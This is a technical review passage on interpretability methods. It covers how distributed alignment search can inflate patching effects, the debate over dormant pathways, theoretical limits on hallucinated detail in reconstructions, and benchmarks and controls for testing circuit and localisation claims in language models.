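The image methods do not transfer directly to attention heads. An upsampler can use a detailed photograph as a guide because neighbouring pixels of the same colour usually belong together. The heads of a layer have no such guide, and their numbering is arbitrary. When two heads with effects of +3.0 and −2.9 produce a layer effect of +0.1, a trained refiner would need other information to separate them, such as their gradients, weights or behaviour on earlier prompts. It would also need exact fine maps to learn from, and each of those takes one patched run per component.

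## When does learned refinement create effects the network does not have?

Researchers also use training to choose what to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in an activation so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. It can find a variable that a network spreads over many neurons. But because training selects directions for their effect, it can also select one that affects the output only when patched.

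### Training a direction to patch

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. For a single direction, it works as follows.

1. Choose a location and a variable. On the indirect-object task, the location could be the residual stream at the last token, and the variable could be whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence.
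2. Collect pairs of prompts, a base and a source, that differ in this variable. For each pair, note the answer the model should give to the base prompt if the variable had its value from the source prompt.
3. Start from a random direction d of length 1. Run the base prompt, but change its activation from h to h + (d · Δ)d, where Δ is the source activation minus the base activation. The base activation now has the source's value along d and keeps its own value along every perpendicular direction.
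4. Measure how far the output is from the desired answer, and use the gradient to turn d slightly. The network's weights stay fixed. Repeat over all pairs.

The method extends to several perpendicular directions. In the benchmark *MIB* (2025), the experimenter chooses how many to use in advance, while a variant described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the number along with the directions.

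In the two original experiments, DAS found directions that perfectly matched the expected variables. One variable recorded a simple equality relation, and the other recorded whether one word entails another. The entailment representation could be split further into representations of the individual words, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the learned unit is the smallest one the network uses.

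### A part that does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching a single learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the entire activation, even though the full patch copies that direction too. They tested 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks, and measured how far each patch moved the logit difference between the source's answer and the base's answer.

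The clearest comparison is at the last state, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. The model computes its logits from this state alone, so copying all of it from the source run reproduces that run's output and gives exactly the total effect, which is the change from switching the whole prompt. For Qwen2.5-0.5B reading a short positive or negative movie review, a learned direction at this state moved the answer by 3.0 times the total effect. Across the six small models tested on this task, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Over all models and tasks, the learned direction exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases.

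In 2024, Tigges and other researchers reported a result that attracted attention because it looked like strong localisation. A single sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole layer scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% could be chance. The results at the last state are much stronger evidence.

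### Why the parts must add up

Let w be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. To first order, a patch that moves the activation by v changes the score by w · v. Copying the whole activation moves it by Δ, so its first-order effect is w · Δ, as in attribution patching.

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit directions d₁, d₂, ..., dₙ. Patching along one of them moves the activation by (dⱼ · Δ)dⱼ and has the effect

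e(dⱼ) = (w · dⱼ)(dⱼ · Δ).

The separate movements add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ, the total effect. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

Suppose that the activation has two coordinates, the gradient is (1, 1) and the change is (3, −2).

| Patch | Movement of the activation | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
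| Whole activation | (3, −2) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Second coordinate | (0, −2) | −2 |
| Best single direction | (2.775, 0.275) | 3.05 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best | (0.225, −2.275) | −2.05 |

The best direction bisects the angle between w and Δ. Its effect is half the sum of w · Δ and the product of the lengths of w and Δ, here ½(1 + √26) ≈ 3.05. The two coordinates might be real opposing mechanisms, like heads 10.0 and 10.7 of GPT-2 small. But patching along the best direction also raises the second coordinate by 0.275, whereas switching the prompt lowers it by 2.

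An excess doesn't require opposing mechanisms. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with the same gradient, (1, 1), and a change of (1, 0). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and the second coordinate doesn't change between the prompts. Patching the best direction has an effect of 1.21 because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21 only because it moves that coordinate back.

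If all prompt pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between the gradient and the average change in the activation:

largest effect / whole effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last state was 79.7 degrees, giving a ratio of about 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz could compute this angle before training any direction, and used it to predict the largest effect, typically to within about 2 to 6%. The formula doesn't cover tasks with many answers. On the indirect-object task with twenty names, no single direction reached the total effect in any model, because different name pairs have different gradients. Sets of 16 or more directions again exceeded the total effect.

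### The training objective sets the size

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling until the desired answer has a probability of 1. Suppose the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 30%. Copying the whole last state reproduces that 30%, but cross-entropy is lower at 90%, so training moves towards directions with a larger effect than the network produces on the source prompt.

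Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective and kept the same random starting directions. When they used squared error to train each patch to match the pair's total effect, the patch's effect was a median of 3.0% away from that total. When they trained with cross-entropy, the median was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

They also tried CDAS, a version of DAS proposed in 2026 by Bao and others, who argue that maximising the probability of an answer makes interventions prone to overfitting. CDAS instead trains the patched run to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token, so its target for "terrible" in the example above is 30%. At the last state, CDAS gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, although single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Matching the whole distribution therefore removes the typical excess there but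 doesn't guarantee the right size in any one case.

The excess also affects comparisons between methods. CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks localisation methods by the size of their effects, typically gives DAS two to three times the score of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps and found that DAS led because it produced larger effects than whole-state patching in the same places, not because it found better places. CausalGym also publishes scores that subtract performance on a control task with arbitrary labels. On these scores, DAS typically did no better than whole-state patching in seven of the nine model sizes.

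### Excess inside the network

Deeper inside the network, a single location usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference for a learned direction is the effect of copying the whole state at that location. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison at 18,221 locations, each a region of the sentence at one layer. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state did at 16,489 of them.

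In the movie review, copying the whole state at the verb ("cherished" or "hated") in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Holding the later attention weights at their values from the base run removed nearly all of the difference. Patching the learned direction had increased the attention that the last position pays to the verb, while copying the whole state had not. Over all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

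At 4,300 locations, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect. But a map of learned effects would mark all of these locations as active, so it would show location less precisely than ordinary patching.

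CDAS doesn't solve this problem. At 3,720 of the 4,630 locations where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, it still found a direction with a significant effect. CDAS is trained to match the full output of the source run, which none of these locations can produce by itself. A squared-error objective that targeted the total effect failed for the same reason. The learned effects came close to the effect of copying the whole state at a location only when the objective targeted that effect. Training produces this agreement, so it doesn't confirm that the direction represents the intended variable.

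Spurious effects come from the choice of direction, and even an untrained direction can create them. Summed over all locations outside the indirect-object task, the effect of patching along the average difference between the two classes of prompt was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. The ratio was 0.93 for the average gradient and 2.11 for the direction halfway between the two.

The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the last state. At 4,894 locations, at least one training run produced an effect above the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, since both effects come from real runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz base a reporting check on this comparison.

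### Can a patch wake a dormant pathway?

Researchers were arguing about such effects before anyone had measured how common they are. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how a patch can combine two unrelated directions. The disconnected direction has a different value in each prompt but no influence on the output. The dormant direction could change the output but has nearly the same value in both prompts. Patching either one alone has almost no effect on the output. Patching along their sum moves the activation by an amount that depends on the difference in the disconnected part, and some of that movement is along the dormant direction.

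Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output. Yet when the network runs normally, x affects the output only through the third value, which the patch didn't change.

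Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in the neuron activations of MLP layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The layer's output weights compress 3,072 neuron values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations are disconnected. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it changed the preferred name. A removal above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

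| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP layer doesn't shift the output toward the wrong name at all. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues even found a direction in its activations with a stronger effect. They consider the residual direction faithful, partly because removing its disconnected part changes little. All information from earlier layers also has to pass through the residual stream, so no component can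 bypass the patch.

They got similar results for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned MLP direction could make the model give another subject's answer, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect, and the learned direction stopped working when they removed its disconnected part. They also proved that any such patch corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's output weights. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to where edits work.

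Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common because it can arise wherever two components communicate through the residual stream with an unused MLP between them. The MLP's neurons respond to the signal, which provides the disconnected direction, and its output weights can usually reproduce the signal, which provides the dormant direction. Their argument is informal, and their experiments cover only the two tasks.

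*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger helped to develop DAS.) The paper argues that the test for a disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), since the third value carries the number. Part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so under this test the correct direction would count as an illusion. The paper argues more generally that, in distributed representations, it is normal for activations to vary in directions that later layers ignore.

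The toy example shows a real problem with the test, but the result depends on scaling. The remainder is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 before patching gives an output of 5, so the test would accept the correct direction, but it would also accept (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect and the correct direction keeps only 20%. Neither version of the test properly separates the two directions in this network.

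Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. The MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, while the model gets 91.6% of prompts right and Wu and colleagues' own DAS experiments have reached about 85%. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues, however, consider the 46.7% reduction in logit difference large for a single component. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker for the experiments on facts, where the learned directions did change the model's answers.

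If better evidence for dormant pathways appeared, Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn what an intervention could make a network do. But an effect map is supposed to show which parts produce a behaviour on given prompts, so a pathway that carries no signal until someone patches it is an artefact in such a map.

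Comparing a learned direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole state doesn't detect every dormant pathway. In the three-value network, the two effects are equal, so the comparison misses the misleading direction. In MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the comparison detects the problem, since patching the learned direction removes 46.7% of the logit difference and patching the whole layer increases it by 8%. But the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. An excess therefore shows that the network doesn't produce all of a direction's effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction is the wrong one.

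### Why trained reconstructors invent detail

DAS can inflate an effect because its objective targets a larger effect than the network produces. A trained reconstructor, such as an upsampler for image features, can add false detail because its data are consistent with more than one reconstruction. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove limits that hold for any reconstruction method, trained or not.

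Let D be the largest distance between any two realistic objects that could have produced a given reading, allowing for noise. If a method returns a single answer, that answer must be at least D/2 away from one of these two objects, so the method's worst-case error is at least D/2.

In the example with two cancelling heads, the layer reading of +0.1 fits head effects of either (3.0, −2.9) or (0.1, 0). These maps are 4.1 apart, so any refiner that receives only the layer reading is off by at least 2.05 on one of them. If its training examples all had a single active head per layer, it would probably return (0.1, 0). More training examples could change which map it returns, but its error on one of the two would still be at least 2.05.

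A second theorem concerns invented details. Iagaru and colleagues say that a method hallucinates a detail of size η if it returns an object close to the truth plus the detail, within η, and at least η away from the truth itself. Suppose that the method returns only realistic objects. It then hallucinates details of any size below D/2 for some object in the set if it meets either of two conditions:

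- Its answer moves by at most η when the noise changes.
- Its answers fit the readings and differ from each other by at most η for the same reading.

These properties are normally desirable. Any method that returns one realistic answer fitting the reading meets the second condition. Adding noise to the training data, a common way to make a network more stable, doesn't prevent hallucination, because stability is the first condition for it.

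D is also an upper limit on the size of any false detail a method can create, provided its outputs are realistic and fit the readings. Any such detail changes the readings by at most twice the noise level. Researchers estimate D from examples that share a reading. A finite set of examples gives an underestimate, so half the estimate is a valid lower limit on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper limit.

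Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on blurred, shrunken pictures of handwritten digits. They trained three networks to restore the pictures at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test pictures almost perfectly, including the digits it had not been trained on. The networks trained with noise invented digits, and did so more often at the higher level. At 0.6, for example, a 4 came out as a 9. The closest pairs of shrunken pictures were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so this much noise was enough to make different digits indistinguishable. The training set therefore influenced the result mainly where the input picture no longer determined it.

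One experiment on brain scans used a U-Net, a standard reconstruction network, on data that simulated scanning eight times faster than normal. The experiment altered real scans in ways the reduced measurements could barely register, such as adding a cyst or removing blood vessels. The altered scans looked realistic, but the network's reconstructions showed no sign of the changes, so the network would miss such a cyst in a real patient. A larger mass did leave a trace in the measurements, so a reconstruction that fits the data could not show one that wasn't there.

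They then measured errors on 1,686 pairs of scans that differed in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain. The worst error for each pair was usually larger than the lower limit, but of the same order. The pairs were artificial because no two real scans in the collection had similar enough measurements.

The satellite test used Sentinel-2 images, in which each pixel covers 10 metres, and a generative model that enlarges them to 2.5 metres per pixel. The coarse images did not show whether certain buildings were damaged, so no method could recover that from them. Removing a whole group of houses did change the coarse images. Iagaru and colleagues also divided the images into small patches, which gave them many real pairs with matching coarse versions. On these patches, the errors reached the lower limit. The researchers suggest that the model returned something near the middle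 of the possible answers, which keeps the worst error small but blurs the picture.

A reconstructor can invent less detail by leaving the picture blurred, but ordinary accuracy scores may not show whether it has blurred detail or invented it. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) splits reconstructed pictures into local textures at several scales. For each texture, it uses calibration pictures to set a range that should contain the true value, then measures how far the true value falls outside that range. Tests on astronomical and ordinary photographs found a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, and networks with similar accuracy sometimes invented different amounts of detail. Computing this score requires the true picture.

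## How can real detail be told from an artefact?

Nobody knows the true effect map of a trained language model, so researchers test a sharpened map indirectly. Each test catches some artefacts and misses others.

### Re-blurring the map

An experimenter can check a refined map by computing the measurements it implies and comparing them with the actual readings. In the equation y = Ax + w, the implied measurements are the refined map multiplied by A. Suppose a layer has a measured effect of 0.1 and a refiner assigns effects of 3.0 and −2.0 to its two heads. The map implies a layer effect of 1.0, so it is wrong unless noise or an interaction between the heads accounts for the difference of 0.9.

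Passing this test is much weaker evidence. The maps (3.0, −2.9) and (0.1, 0) both imply 0.1, because they differ by a pattern in the null space, which re-blurring erases. A close match can even be a bad sign. In the earlier example of plain inversion, the wrong map, (2.5, −0.5), reproduces both noisy readings exactly, while the true map, (2, 0), misses each by 0.05. Ranking maps by re-blurring error would put the wrong one first. It is safer to reject maps whose error exceeds the noise and treat the rest as tied.

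For heatmaps, the result also depends on using the right blur. Suppose a cell has a heat of 1.0, its neighbours are cooler, and an upsampler gives 0.92 to the three quarters of the cell that show a dog and 0.28 to the quarter that shows grass. The average over the cell is 0.76 instead of 1.0, so the map fails if the blur is a plain average. Any upsampler that takes weighted averages will lower a peak like this one. But a plain average is not the true blur, because a cell's receptive field is much wider than the cell. FeatUp's training already enforces a match under a learned blur, so a match under that blur only confirms that the training worked.

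### Fresh experiments

A stronger test is to check the map's predictions for experiments that were not used to fit it. Suppose component 1 has an effect of 2, component 2 has none, and every experiment used for fitting changes both together. The maps (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then reproduce every reading. A new experiment that changes only component 2 gives 0, which rules out the last two.

Erramilli exposed and suppressed the planted false component, which matched a real one throughout the fitting data, by using sparse recovery and then checking the result on independently drawn combinations. A hundred more experiments that changed both components together would fit all three maps equally well, so some of the new combinations have to change one component without the other.

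Interactions make such coincidences harder to avoid. If components 3 and 4 are both on in exactly those experiments in which components 1 and 2 are both on, the two pairs have identical columns even if no two single components do. Erramilli says that a harder test, using a false pair that imitates a true pair, has yet to be run. Success on fresh experiments is also evidence only for the sizes of change and kinds of prompt that the experimenter tried.

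### A reference that involves no training

A direction trained to change the output will often pass a test on new prompts, because its training rewarded changing the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions often have larger effects than the whole activation. They propose comparing every learned direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.

1. Copy the whole state, alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and take the larger of its own effect and the effect it adds to the other region. Compute an interval by resampling the test pairs.
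2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses this location.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with later attention weights frozen, to see whether the effect depends on redirecting attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each effect given as a fraction of the change from switching the whole prompt. The last row comes from a second sentence, about a doctor and a vaccination.

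| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 12% |

Without the reference, "cherished" and "very" would look like two of the most important places in the network. A ratio below 1, as for "sweet", is no evidence against a direction, because the whole state may need a second region to have its full effect. The check can also miss a place that matters only in combination with two or more other regions. A direction can pass the check and still be the wrong one, as in the three-value network.

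### Controls with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends an equivalent control for neural networks, which is to repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Its demonstration ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised language model. Both a search for correlated activations and a small classifier trained on the activations appeared to find sentiment in the model.

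A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the weak correlations in that demonstration. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to identify as artefacts. Comparing the trained network with a random one detects structure that comes from the architecture and the input text alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this control is too coarse to check single locations, because it compares whole networks.

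A common control is to change randomly chosen neurons in the same trained network. Cammarata's essay on clean neurons reports that removing 18 selected neurons changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, but it stayed at 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much such a control can establish, but did not retest those neurons.

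Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supply a constant signal that the model needs, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city. Patching in values from another question can reveal this when a random-neuron control can't.

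### How localisation methods rank when the answer is known

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes a transformer trained to solve the indirect-object task through a circuit that the researchers chose. A method scores each edge, and its result is the probability that a random edge in the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. Pretrained models have no known circuit, so the benchmark instead builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average, where 0 is best.

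| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, from inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
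| Integrated gradients, from activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients from the inputs did best on average over all models and tasks. Exact edge patching, which the gradient methods are meant to approximate, did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. The benchmark's researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it changes one edge at a time, which may be a poor guide to the effect of leaving out many edges together.

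Later entries brought modest and uneven gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition using the same benchmark. One team dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Their method gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A method that scores whole paths reached 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

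Another team averaged the scores of four methods and led on the benchmark's second measure, average faithfulness. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the combined method reached 2.43, against 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for integrated gradients from the inputs. Values this far above 1 mean that the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the whole model does, as expected of circuits that leave out the Negative Name Movers. A high score on this measure is therefore evidence that a method finds helpful edges, but not that it finds the complete circuit.

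*MIB* also ranks methods that look for a variable inside an activation, by how often a patch produces the answer implied by the variable's new value. For the position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question, directions trained with distributed alignment search (DAS) averaged 78% over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 57% for selected neurons, 56% for sparse autoencoder features and 49% for the whole activation. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, trained directions and neurons both scored 52%. The lead of trained directions may be partly inflated. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 cases in which a learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect at the last state, and in 555 of them its accuracy was also significantly higher than that of whole-state patching.

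These rankings apply at a fairly coarse scale. As Arora and colleagues note, the benchmark's circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, so a good rank doesn't show that a method can locate neurons.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Most circuit searches use faithfulness both to find a circuit and to judge it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether a better faithfulness score goes with better recovery. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's when signals outside the circuit were replaced. They measured recovery by how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts, with replacement values always taken from other prompts.

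The circuits came from four discovery methods applied to four tasks in pretrained models. When the score also used replacement values from other prompts, the circuit with the better score did worse on the check in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs across the methods, by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Setting the outside signals to zero was much riskier. The researchers tested this on the task of choosing a later year, using circuits they had made by editing a published one. It raised the share of wrong rankings from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

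Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the components inside the circuit. In 96 of 100 pairs with a persistent wrong ranking, they corrected the ranking by restoring some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so a set could succeed by chance, but it counted only if it also corrected the ranking on separate prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

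Agreement on new prompts tests only behaviour, and a circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism from the model's. The study's planted models, whose true circuits are known, come closer to testing whether the mechanism has been recovered. In one of them, when signals from outside the circuit were set to zero, the true circuit scored lower than an altered circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, although the altered circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When the outside signals were replaced with signals from other prompts, this happened in 1.1% of comparisons. The choice of replacement can therefore determine whether the true circuit scores higher than an altered one.

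### How far planted results transfer

Exact edge patching was the best method on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task and the worst on the planted circuit for the same task, so a ranking from one known circuit is a poor guide to choosing a method for a pretrained model. Planted models are more useful for refuting claims that a method works in general, since a method that misses a known circuit can't be reliable everywhere.

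Planted models also tend to be easier cases, since most compiled programs lack the interactions of trained models. In circuits that Geng and colleagues found by automatic discovery, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs in pretrained models and 8.7% in planted ones when the replacement signals came from other prompts. The two groups also differ in their tasks and models, so the factor of two only roughly indicates how much easier planted models are.

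Circuits worked out by hand in pretrained models are a less reliable test than a known answer planted in a model. One published circuit, for completing Python function documentation, matched the model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts, and three of the four automatic methods did better on average.

### Different circuits that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 that compute the function perfectly on their own. On average, each of these has about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

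Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced this number, up to about four functions. Large language models have to do far more with each neuron, so one could hope that they leave less room for alternative explanations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found alternative circuits in GPT-2 as well. They searched for a circuit that performs the indirect-object task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Both circuits gave the right name every time. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about 4% of their combined total. The researchers even found a three-edge circuit, and none of its edges was essential for finding another good circuit.

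Deleting the first circuit from GPT-2 cuts accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between the names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges and the rest of the network remain in place. The second circuit can do the task when everything else is silenced, but it doesn't take over when only the first is missing, so its success in isolation doesn't show that GPT-2 normally runs both circuits side by side. Some of the alternative circuits may therefore be products of the search, much as training can find a direction that affects the output only when patched.

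The same problem appears at a finer scale in the neurons behind Yavuz's "Simba" answers. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character into the riddle about Scar. Similar patches on other two-step questions usually switched the answer to the intermediate one, such as France instead of Paris. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that switched the answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. Such alternatives seemed more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

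*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models and found that finer units don't solve the problem. Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were much the same each time they were extracted, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were more specific to their task but much less consistent.

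Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference theory to distinguish the claims that different kinds of evidence support. A correlation between a layer's activations and refusals supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer. An intervention on the layer supports the claim that the change alters the refusal rate on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new attacks. Circuit discovery also relies on interventions, so its result is an effect of the chosen ablation and "not yet a unique localisation".

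A third kind of claim is about what the model would have done on a particular prompt if something inside it had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too strict for a specified change to an activation, because a researcher can rerun the network with that change. Claims about changing a concept, such as whether the model represents a request as harmful, are harder to verify because nobody knows exactly which activations would have to change.

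An explanation is identifiable if the available experiments rule out every rival. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR gate), each looks like the whole circuit when run alone. To show that they are redundant, an experiment must remove them separately and then together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce a behaviour. When several models merely fit the same data, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, much as regularised inversion does.

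### Does localisation help with editing?

Researchers also hoped that a good map of a network would show where to change it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues reported that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit when changing a fact.

This has several possible explanations. Causal tracing restores activations, and its peak depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Editing changes weights, and an edit can work wherever it adds enough of the new answer to the residual stream, even if the network doesn't normally retrieve the fact there. Makelov and colleagues' proof that patches along MLP directions correspond to weight edits supports the second explanation.

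Later work supports separating the two questions. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest, but did not test, that an edit trained to remove unwanted behaviour could suppress it through a route the network doesn't use and leave the original route in place. The single strongest location may also be a poor target for an edit, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

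Better measurement can improve control if the quantity measured is the one the intervention will change. Erramilli trained a small transformer on sequences generated by two independent hidden processes, whose exact states can be computed, and steered the model's internal estimate of the first process. Erramilli compared ten ways of reading that estimate, keeping the controller and steering direction the same, and found that larger reading errors went with larger steering errors (a rank correlation of 0.95).

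In a second test, Erramilli deliberately mixed the two processes in both the reading and the steering direction. The squared error on the target fell from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 obtained with the exact reading. But the unrelated second state moved about twice as much as it did with the exact reading (0.079 against 0.037), which a test of the target alone would have missed.
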